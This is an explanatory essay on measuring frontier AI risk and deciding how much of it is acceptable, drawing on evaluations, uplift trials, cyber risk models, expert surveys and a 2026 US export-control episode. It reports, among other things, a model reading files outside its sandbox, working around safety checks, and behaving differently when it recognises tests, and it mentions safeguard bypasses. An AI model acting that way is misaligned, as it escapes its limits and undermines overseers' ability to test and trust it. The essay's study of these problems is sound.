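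Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect an even chance that it will fail in the next 1,000 hours. A developer's good record is weak evidence too. After n successes in n attempts, the paper's formula puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For a developer that has safely released 10 models, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that the next release goes wrong. The formula assumes that all the releases are alike and that nothing else is known about them, so it doesn't estimate the risk of any real model.

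AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can send prompts to thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that engineers could measure very low failure rates in a system that receives few inputs and is quick to test. At a tenth of a cent per prompt, 3 billion trials would cost $3 million, which a large AI company could afford. Judging the answers would be harder, because if an automatic grader wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, people would have to check 3 million answers.

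Even then, the developer would have measured only how often the model gives a dangerous answer. A risk limit applies to how often such answers lead to deaths, which a test can't show. The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another.

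### Scores that are hard to interpret

Developers can't observe catastrophes in a test, so they mostly measure a model's abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, contains several examples of how hard the results are to interpret.

On a test of practical virology knowledge, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. The previous model, Mythos 5, scored 0.59, although Anthropic considers the newer model more capable overall. Claude Opus 5 had beaten Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56, but after Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 won by 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic didn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right. But if a regulator had set a limit of 0.57, the update would have changed which of the two models exceeded it.

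In another test, models design DNA fragments that could get past the screening used by gene synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test because the automatic grader may approve a design that wouldn't produce a working virus and reject one that might. A version of the model without safeguards was also tested on running influence campaigns, and its score fell in the range for one of Anthropic's manipulation tiers. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the campaign's targets were simulated people and the test appeared to be saturated, with models now scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart.

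Expert opinion doesn't always settle how dangerous a model is. Two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4, the score for a model no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower tier for chemical and biological weapons, but acknowledged that it was hard to be fully confident of this. In June, Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was still below the upper tier, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

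### Models that recognise a test

A test result is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones.

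If half the transcripts were tests, a model with an AUROC of 0.76 would classify at least 65% of all transcripts correctly with the best possible cutoff. All 12 models could therefore pass the 60% line that Raman and colleagues proposed. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether a transcript was a test, and a model may not consider that unless asked. The scores also depended on the wording of the questions. Some fell by up to 0.08 when every model got the same fixed set, so even the ability to recognise a test is hard to measure.

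Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a study of openly available models that found small effects at most. In practice, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly guessed which web research test it was taking, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

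This also weakens the 3 ÷ n rule. If a model behaves well in 10,000 tests but can tell that they are tests, the rule gives an upper limit for its failure rate in tests but not with real users.

### Two experiments with novices

Uplift experiments come closer to measuring risk than test scores do. Two such studies from February 2026 used models from about the same period but produced very different results.

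Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the larger trial in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

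So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't show much about the effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27% and 12%. With the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group still got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining the results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

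That range is wide enough to affect a model's tier. Anterola and colleagues described a possible threshold for biological weapons at a 10% chance that a model doubles an attacker's probability of success. The chance that AI doubled success on a typical task was about 13%, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well. By that measure, the models of mid-2025 would cross the threshold, although the trial found no significant effect. A larger trial with the same central estimate would have a narrower range and might put the models below the threshold. The comparison is rough because laboratory tasks are only part of an attack.

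In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied biology tasks done on a computer. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each under one of the two conditions. Across eight sets of problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, they also outperformed experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a more skilled user might get better results.

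The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' other findings support this. Their participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. A real attacker would need both kinds of skill, so neither 1.4 nor 4.16 is the right figure for calculating the risk of a whole attack.

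The result of a risk test also depends on what the model is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a known pandemic virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. People using Beam scored lower, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models already available. The trial had no group with only the internet, so it didn't measure how much either model helps.

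### Attackers change their methods

A valve fails at a fairly steady rate, but attackers look for the weakest point in a defence and try something else when a developer repairs it. If a safety filter blocks all 10,000 dangerous requests in a test, it probably misses fewer than 3 in 10,000 requests of that kind. But if somebody finds a wording that gets past the filter and posts it online, it may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it. The original measurement was correct, but it no longer describes the requests that attackers send.

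Adding a second safeguard may help less than expected. Littlewood and Strigini discuss programs that separate teams write to do the same job, so that one can take over when another fails. These programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and AI safeguards could too. Suppose a model answers 1 in 100 dangerous requests and a separate filter misses 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, only 1 in 10,000 gets through. But if the filter misses a third of the dangerous requests that the model answers, 1 in 300 gets through, and attackers will look for those requests.

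The number of attackers can also change. A model that makes attacks easier may lead people to attempt one who otherwise would not have, while better defences may discourage others. Analysts estimating the risk of misuse therefore have to predict people's decisions as well as the model's behaviour.

### A quantitative model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The paper first estimates these four factors for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimates how each would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking problems of a given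 difficulty.

Errors grow when analysts multiply uncertain numbers. If each of the four factors could be off by a factor of two, their product could be off by as much as a factor of 16. Independent errors would partly cancel out, so the product would typically be off by a factor of about four.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and nine agreed. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, with a range for each. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their figures. They agreed much more closely about probabilities than about the number of attackers or the damage, and they disagreed more about these two quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's estimate was only a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, apparently made without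 taking that value into account.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. Some experts were therefore about as confident when they were far from their colleagues as when they agreed with them, so the experts' stated ranges would be a poor basis for setting a safety margin.

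Because the process took so much of the experts' time, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate experts for all nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined the factors, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

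The published error bars are also easy to misread, because they cover only the middle half of the simulated outcomes. In the human experts' results, a few extremely costly outcomes pulled the average above the top of the bar. A limit on average yearly damage would therefore depend heavily on the cases the experts understood least.

In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts had given narrower ranges than those used for attacks without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They see more value in publishing numbers so that experts can find exactly where they disagree.

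### No complete list of failures

Aviation engineers can list an aircraft's failure conditions because each system has a known purpose. A general-purpose model may write software, tutor children, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, and its users keep finding new uses for it. Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios to represent a much larger number of possible cyberattacks. Even adding up the risks of every known scenario would leave out any dangers that nobody has thought of.

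Caputo and colleagues consider it difficult or impossible to map every harmful scenario for such a model. They suggest starting with a representative set, including safeguard failures and unexpected interactions between several systems. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it leaves the total risk unknown. If the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 100,000 a year, the total risk could be close to that or many times higher.

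Developers discover some failures only by watching a model at work. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside the environment it was supposed to stay in. Through its own monitoring, Anthropic found that the model sometimes worked around safety checks to finish a user's task. This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses.

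A figure of just below 1 in 10,000 responses is a genuine failure rate, and regulators could require developers to publish more figures like it. In 100 million responses, it would mean nearly 10,000 cases. But the figure covers only behaviour that monitoring could detect, and it doesn't measure how many cases might have led to serious harm.

### What incident records contain

Aviation regulators could start from a known accident rate, but the record for frontier AI is far too short to provide one. People have used AI chatbots widely for about four years. If the chatbots had caused no catastrophe in that time, the 3 ÷ n rule would show only that the rate was probably below 0.75 per year. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

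Counting each model separately gives more experience. A hundred models used for a year each would provide 100 model-years and lower the limit to 3 in 100 per model-year. But this treats the models as equally dangerous, even though the newest ones can do things the older ones could not.

Most incidents on record are less serious, and many come from developers' own disclosures. They include the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, and cases from 2025 that Murray and colleagues cite in which AI gave real attackers meaningful help. The number of reports depends partly on how closely developers monitor their models and how much they choose to publish, so a careful company may look more dangerous than a careless one.

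An incident rate also requires a measure of use, such as flight hours in aviation. For AI this could be conversations, completed tasks or hours of unsupervised work, and the choice can change which model looks safer. If one model causes two incidents in a million short conversations and another causes two in 10,000 day-long tasks, the second has 100 times as many incidents per conversation or task, but it might have fewer per hour of work.

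Even a few incidents can change a risk assessment. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from models acting against their developer's intentions from "very low" to "low", saying that disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Because Anthropic gave its estimate in words rather than numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

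### Nuclear power was new too

Some experts at the 2025 AI Action Summit answered the argument that AI is too new for numerical limits by noting that nuclear power was once new too, according to the OECD's account.

The history of nuclear regulation supports this reply. Farmer proposed his limits eight years before anyone could calculate the risk of a whole plant. He stated how much risk he thought should be allowed despite a short accident record, and people can do the same for AI.

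Nuclear engineers also had to check whether a plant met the limit, and for this they had two advantages that AI developers lack. They could collect failure data on pumps, valves and generators, which other industries also used. They also understood the physics well enough to calculate how much heat a reactor core would produce after it shut down and what would happen if the cooling stopped. With this knowledge, they could estimate the chance of a meltdown even though meltdowns were rare.

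Littlewood and Strigini also write that conventional engineers can make a part stronger than it needs to be, because they usually know which stresses will break it, and can improve a proven design in small steps. These methods give much less reassurance about software, because a slight change in the input can produce a completely different result. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about programs that people had written line by line. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that researchers only partly understand, and developers often release a substantially more capable model within months.

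The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 greatly understated its uncertainties, even with good data and known physics. The nuclear example is therefore a good answer to the claim that AI is too new to have a risk limit, but it gives little reason to expect that developers will soon be able to prove they meet one.

### Which risks are closest to being quantified?

Of the risks from AI, cyberattacks come closest to being measurable like a failure rate. Caputo and colleagues point out that cybersecurity has established methods of managing risk and an existing level of crime to compare against. Organisations also have systems for reporting attacks, and AI will probably cause minor damage to weak targets before it can cause major damage to strong ones, which gives analysts some warning. Testers can safely and repeatedly run a complete attack on real software in a laboratory, and companies can express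 most of their losses in money.

The estimates are still rough. Anterola and colleagues use a tenfold range for worldwide cybercrime, and the human and simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' work could differ by more than that. Such figures might reliably separate two tiers whose risks differ by a factor of 1,000, but not two that differ by a factor of three. The estimates are also better for common crimes such as phishing than for an attack on a power grid, which has few precedents.

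For biological weapons, experiments can measure how much AI helps with individual tasks, and larger trials would make those estimates more precise. But nobody can ethically test a whole attack, and real attacks are so rare that estimates of the baseline risk are largely guesswork. Those estimates can determine which tier a model falls into.

Loss of control is the risk furthest from being quantified. It has no baseline from before AI, and Caputo and colleagues consider its severity hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Much of the evidence comes from tests of how models behave in settings that appear unmonitored. A model's ability to recognise an evaluation would undermine these tests more than any others.

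## Why has nobody settled how much AI risk is acceptable?

Suppose every expert agreed that a new model, with its safeguards, would add a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. They could still disagree about whether to release it. One might point out that people run larger risks every day, and another that nobody asked the people who would be killed for their consent. More data wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about values. According to the OECD, participants at the AI Action Summit warned that expressing a limit in numbers can hide how much of it is a value judgement.

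Governments have decided how much risk is acceptable for aircraft and reactors, but for AI, people disagree about how to decide, who should decide and whose gains and losses should count. In June 2026 the US government cited an "unacceptable risk" in an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it didn't publish what level of risk would have been acceptable.

### How safe is safe enough?

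In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a well-known early way to work out how much risk is acceptable. He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities through trial and error, so analysts could infer the acceptable level from accident statistics. He compared the deaths per hour of an activity with its economic benefit, and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose the activity than when somebody imposes it on them. He also found that the acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

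Economists call this approach revealed preference. Regulators reasoned similarly when they based their limits on the existing rate of airliner accidents or the risks British workers already faced.

Starr's factor of 1,000 would make a large difference for AI, because some people choose to use it and others are harmed by someone else's use. If a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death were acceptable for somebody who asks a chatbot for medical advice, the limit would be 1 in 10 million for somebody who could die in an epidemic started by another user.

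*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) challenged Starr's assumption that existing risks reflect an acceptable balance with benefits. In the study, 76 people in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, and thought most of them were too dangerous as they stood. They would tolerate more risk for more benefit, as Starr expected, but how much risk they would accept also depended on whether people had chosen the risk, could control it, understood it and dreaded it.

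By these criteria, the limit for an AI catastrophe should be stricter than for a familiar danger with the same expected number of deaths. The technology is new and poorly understood, one event could kill many people, and most of the victims would have had no say in whether to take the risk. There is good reason to give dread less weight, since a common objection is that it leads governments to spend heavily on rare, frightening dangers while ordinary ones kill more people. The objection doesn't apply to consent or control, which would matter even to someone who felt no fear.

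A more basic problem with applying Starr's method to AI is that people must have some idea how large a risk is before their choices can show that they accept it. Widespread use of chatbots shows that people find them useful, but not that they accept a particular chance of catastrophe, since even the developers don't know what that chance is.

### What 166 experts thought

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how to set limits for AI. The researchers came from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for who should set the thresholds:

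| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The EU's Code of Practice is quite far from the experts' first choice. Its drafters consulted widely on the procedure, but each developer still chooses its own level of acceptable risk.

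The experts had no clear favourite among the ways to justify a risk threshold. They gave similar, moderate support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), but were neutral about revealed preferences (−0.02). This is slightly inconsistent, because limits from aviation and nuclear power are partly based on Starr's reasoning about revealed preferences.

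Participants' answers about the number of tiers depended on the wording of the question. They supported a line above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and one below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). Between the two, they wanted companies to add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate (0.90), which is essentially the British nuclear scheme. Yet they were neutral when asked directly whether there should be two tiers of risk thresholds (0.02). Some may have wanted more than two tiers (0.50).

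They also only weakly supported the statement that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative. It scored 0.62, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. They strongly agreed that a company should examine a model further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but the average was exactly zero for a strict rule, such as barring the model's release. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable risk estimates.

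The two statements with the most support were that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). Participants from companies were less supportive than others of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 compared with 1.33). They were also neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70). A company that based its thresholds on risk would have to decide how much risk it accepts, which it can avoid by defining its tiers by capability alone.

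The survey is better evidence of what specialists thought in 2024 than of what society would accept. Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea. A separate public consultation drew just 45 people.

The experts also gave the public's input less weight (0.66) than any other group's, and some doubted that most people know enough about the technology. That doubt is reasonable when it comes to estimating a risk, but people can decide how much risk to accept without knowing how a language model works.

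### Who should choose the level?

One position is that governments should set the acceptable levels of risk. Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the EU Code, argues in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that common thresholds would be more consistent than letting companies choose their own. He accepts that regulators can't yet define thresholds for every risk, but thinks future rules should work towards explicit levels like aviation's. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, but they have no such power over a company. A common limit would also protect careful developers from losing business to careless ones.

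Opponents reply that a government would have to choose a limit based on little evidence and that no developer could prove it had met the limit. Both points are true today, but they are mainly reasons not to make the limit a condition for a licence. US nuclear regulators chose not to make their safety goals a licence condition, and still found them useful for judging whether their other rules were strict enough.

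Others argue that developers should set their own levels and justify them publicly. Developers know their models best and can revise their tiers within weeks, while a law may take years to change. Papadatos also sees real progress in making companies define their tiers in advance. But a developer earns the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the risk. Supporters can answer that outside checks would expose a company that cheats. Even so, knowing how to build a model does not give a company the right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

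Many researchers would use capability tiers until risk estimates improve. Testers can check today whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but they can't check whether it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Critics can reply that setting a capability tier already means deciding how much risk to accept. A developer that adds safeguards only when its model can help experts, and not when it can help novices, has accepted whatever harm novices might do with it. The best defence of tiers is that a limit testers can enforce protects people better than a stated risk level nobody can measure, even if the limit leaves the accepted risk unstated. This is a convincing case for using tiers temporarily, but they could easily become permanent if no one has the job of working out how much risk each tier allows.

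A fourth group thinks the debate concentrates on the wrong harms. CDT Europe, a civil society organisation in Brussels, objected in its comments on the draft EU Code that the list of systemic risks put speculative catastrophes ahead of harms that were already happening. It found little evidence at the time that AI models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, whereas researchers had documented biased models, leaks of personal data and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. CDT Europe criticised the list, not the idea of tiers, but tiers built around such a list would have the same priorities. The final Code requires every signatory to consider four risks, none of which is discrimination or invasion of privacy, although developers must also look for other risks.

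It is hard to call the danger of cyberattacks speculative after the Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on real software. For biological weapons and loss of control, defenders of the list rely more on severity, arguing that a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a likely but limited one.

CDT Europe's argument is stronger against that reasoning, because the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If a disaster would kill a billion people, a yearly chance of 1 in a million gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 gives 100,000. An analyst could justify almost any priority by choosing the probability that supports it.

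Regulators don't have to convert every harm into a single unit. The experts in the survey strongly supported separate thresholds for different kinds of harm (1.22), so a regulator could limit discrimination without deciding how many unfair job rejections are as bad as one death. The conflict would remain because developers have limited staff and money for safety work. CDT Europe was particularly worried about small companies and open-source projects.

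### Benefits, rivals and borders

Government agencies in other high-risk industries commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its possible harm when they define acceptable risk, according to Behrens and Özcan. This is difficult for AI even when all the numbers are known. Suppose a model would save 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, so on average the model saves a net 400 lives a year. Yet British nuclear inspectors would treat the same risk from a reactor as unacceptable, since their limit for accidents with 100 or more deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year.

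The developer might also be able to delay the release. If six months of extra work would cut the risk to 1 in 100,000 a year, 250 people the model could have saved would die during the delay. Waiting would save more lives in expectation only if people would otherwise use the model for nearly three years or more. Developers usually replace their models sooner, which favours immediate release, but the safeguards might also protect later models, which favours waiting. The answer depends on whether the regulator is judging one model or a series.

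A stricter limit on risk also usually makes a model refuse more harmless requests. CDT Europe warned that broad definitions of risk could restrict legitimate speech and science, because research towards a vaccine can look much like research towards a weapon.

Competition makes a strict limit more expensive. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that US restrictions on model releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. If an equally capable foreign model is already available, the restrictions cost domestic companies business and do little to protect people. The argument is much weaker for a model that is well ahead of its rivals, because withholding it at least gives defenders time to prepare.

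A national government also has little reason to count all the harm. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If an American model contributed to a disaster that affected people in every country equally, a US cost-benefit analysis that counted only American victims would underestimate the harm by a factor of about 25, but could still include most of the developer's profits.

Nuclear regulators have managed without a common international level of acceptable risk. Behrens and Özcan report that France's limit for reactor failure is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times stricter than the US figure. A reactor stays in one place and the people living nearby face the greatest danger, although radiation can cross borders. An AI model can be available everywhere as soon as a developer releases it, so a country with strict rules remains exposed to models released under lax rules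 elsewhere.

### The order to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive security work. On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

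The order had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will obtain a product. Lutnick named China and Russia among the countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

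"Unacceptable risk" is therefore a phrase from an existing export rule, and officials could use it without estimating a probability. Bloomberg also saw the letter and reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because all safeguards have some weaknesses.

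Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more details. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all of them could do it. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns.

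Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick which standards and what strength of evidence his department had applied, whether it had judged other developers' models the same way, and what would persuade it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He added that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

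By then the restrictions were gone. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the terms "should circumstances change", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls on both versions. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless programming requests. It was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

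The government in effect treated the models' risk as intolerable without safeguards. It restricted the models, allowed limited access and then lifted the restrictions after Anthropic improved its protections. But another developer could not tell from this how good its own safeguards had to be. A filter that blocked 90% of attempts might have been enough, or officials might have cared more about something else.

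The government had some good reasons to act as it did. It was responding quickly to a possible security threat, and publishing the evidence could have helped attackers. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis to the concern about foreign intelligence services, although it called a licence requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented. Even the Center for American Progress' strongly critical *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepted that the action may have been legitimate.

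Officials have a better case for keeping the evidence secret than for keeping the criteria secret. They could announce, for instance, that they will restrict a model if a bypass gives users hacking abilities that no other public model offers, without describing any particular bypass. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical thresholds through an existing export control category. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls for public guidance on the threat and what a company must do to remove it.

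The government has since made its process more formal but has kept much of it secret. A June executive order required agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models to cover and gave the National Security Agency the final say, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for these models in early August but did not publish it. In June it had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

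Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want a law that would let the government block or restrict dangerous models through a clear process. The Center also wants mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would establish who decides, but Congress or an agency would still have to define how much risk justifies a restriction.

### Standards and international proposals

Standards organisations have mostly described how to manage AI risk and left the acceptable level to others. The 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does not prescribe risk tolerance. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard from the same year, each organisation defines its own risk criteria.

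In Europe, developers of the most capable models can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard replaces it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on standards for the AI Act since 2023, but the Commission asked them to cover high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, not the systemic risks of general-purpose models. A later standard could set a common risk level. A technical committee would then make a choice that the nuclear industry's regulators reached through public inquiries, consultations and a decision by a public authority.

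Companies are also working on a narrower standard. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass Amazon found would get a low score on the first criterion. With such a scale, both sides could have described the problem in the same terms in June, but officials would still have had to decide which score was too high.

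Most international proposals concern red lines, which a model must not cross whatever safeguards it has. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. These red lines cover AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their developers about any of these. The scientists did not define terms such as "serious financial losses" and "substantially increase" with numbers. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and organisations called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

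Some proposals would add an international body to monitor developers. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI projects might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 to assess evidence, but the panel cannot inspect companies or set limits.

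Even the IAEA does not set a worldwide level of acceptable risk. Many of its safety standards are not legally binding, and Behrens and Özcan note that the agency leaves the detailed thresholds to national authorities. An AI agency that worked the same way could check whether developers were reporting their models' abilities honestly, while each country still decided for itself how much risk to accept.
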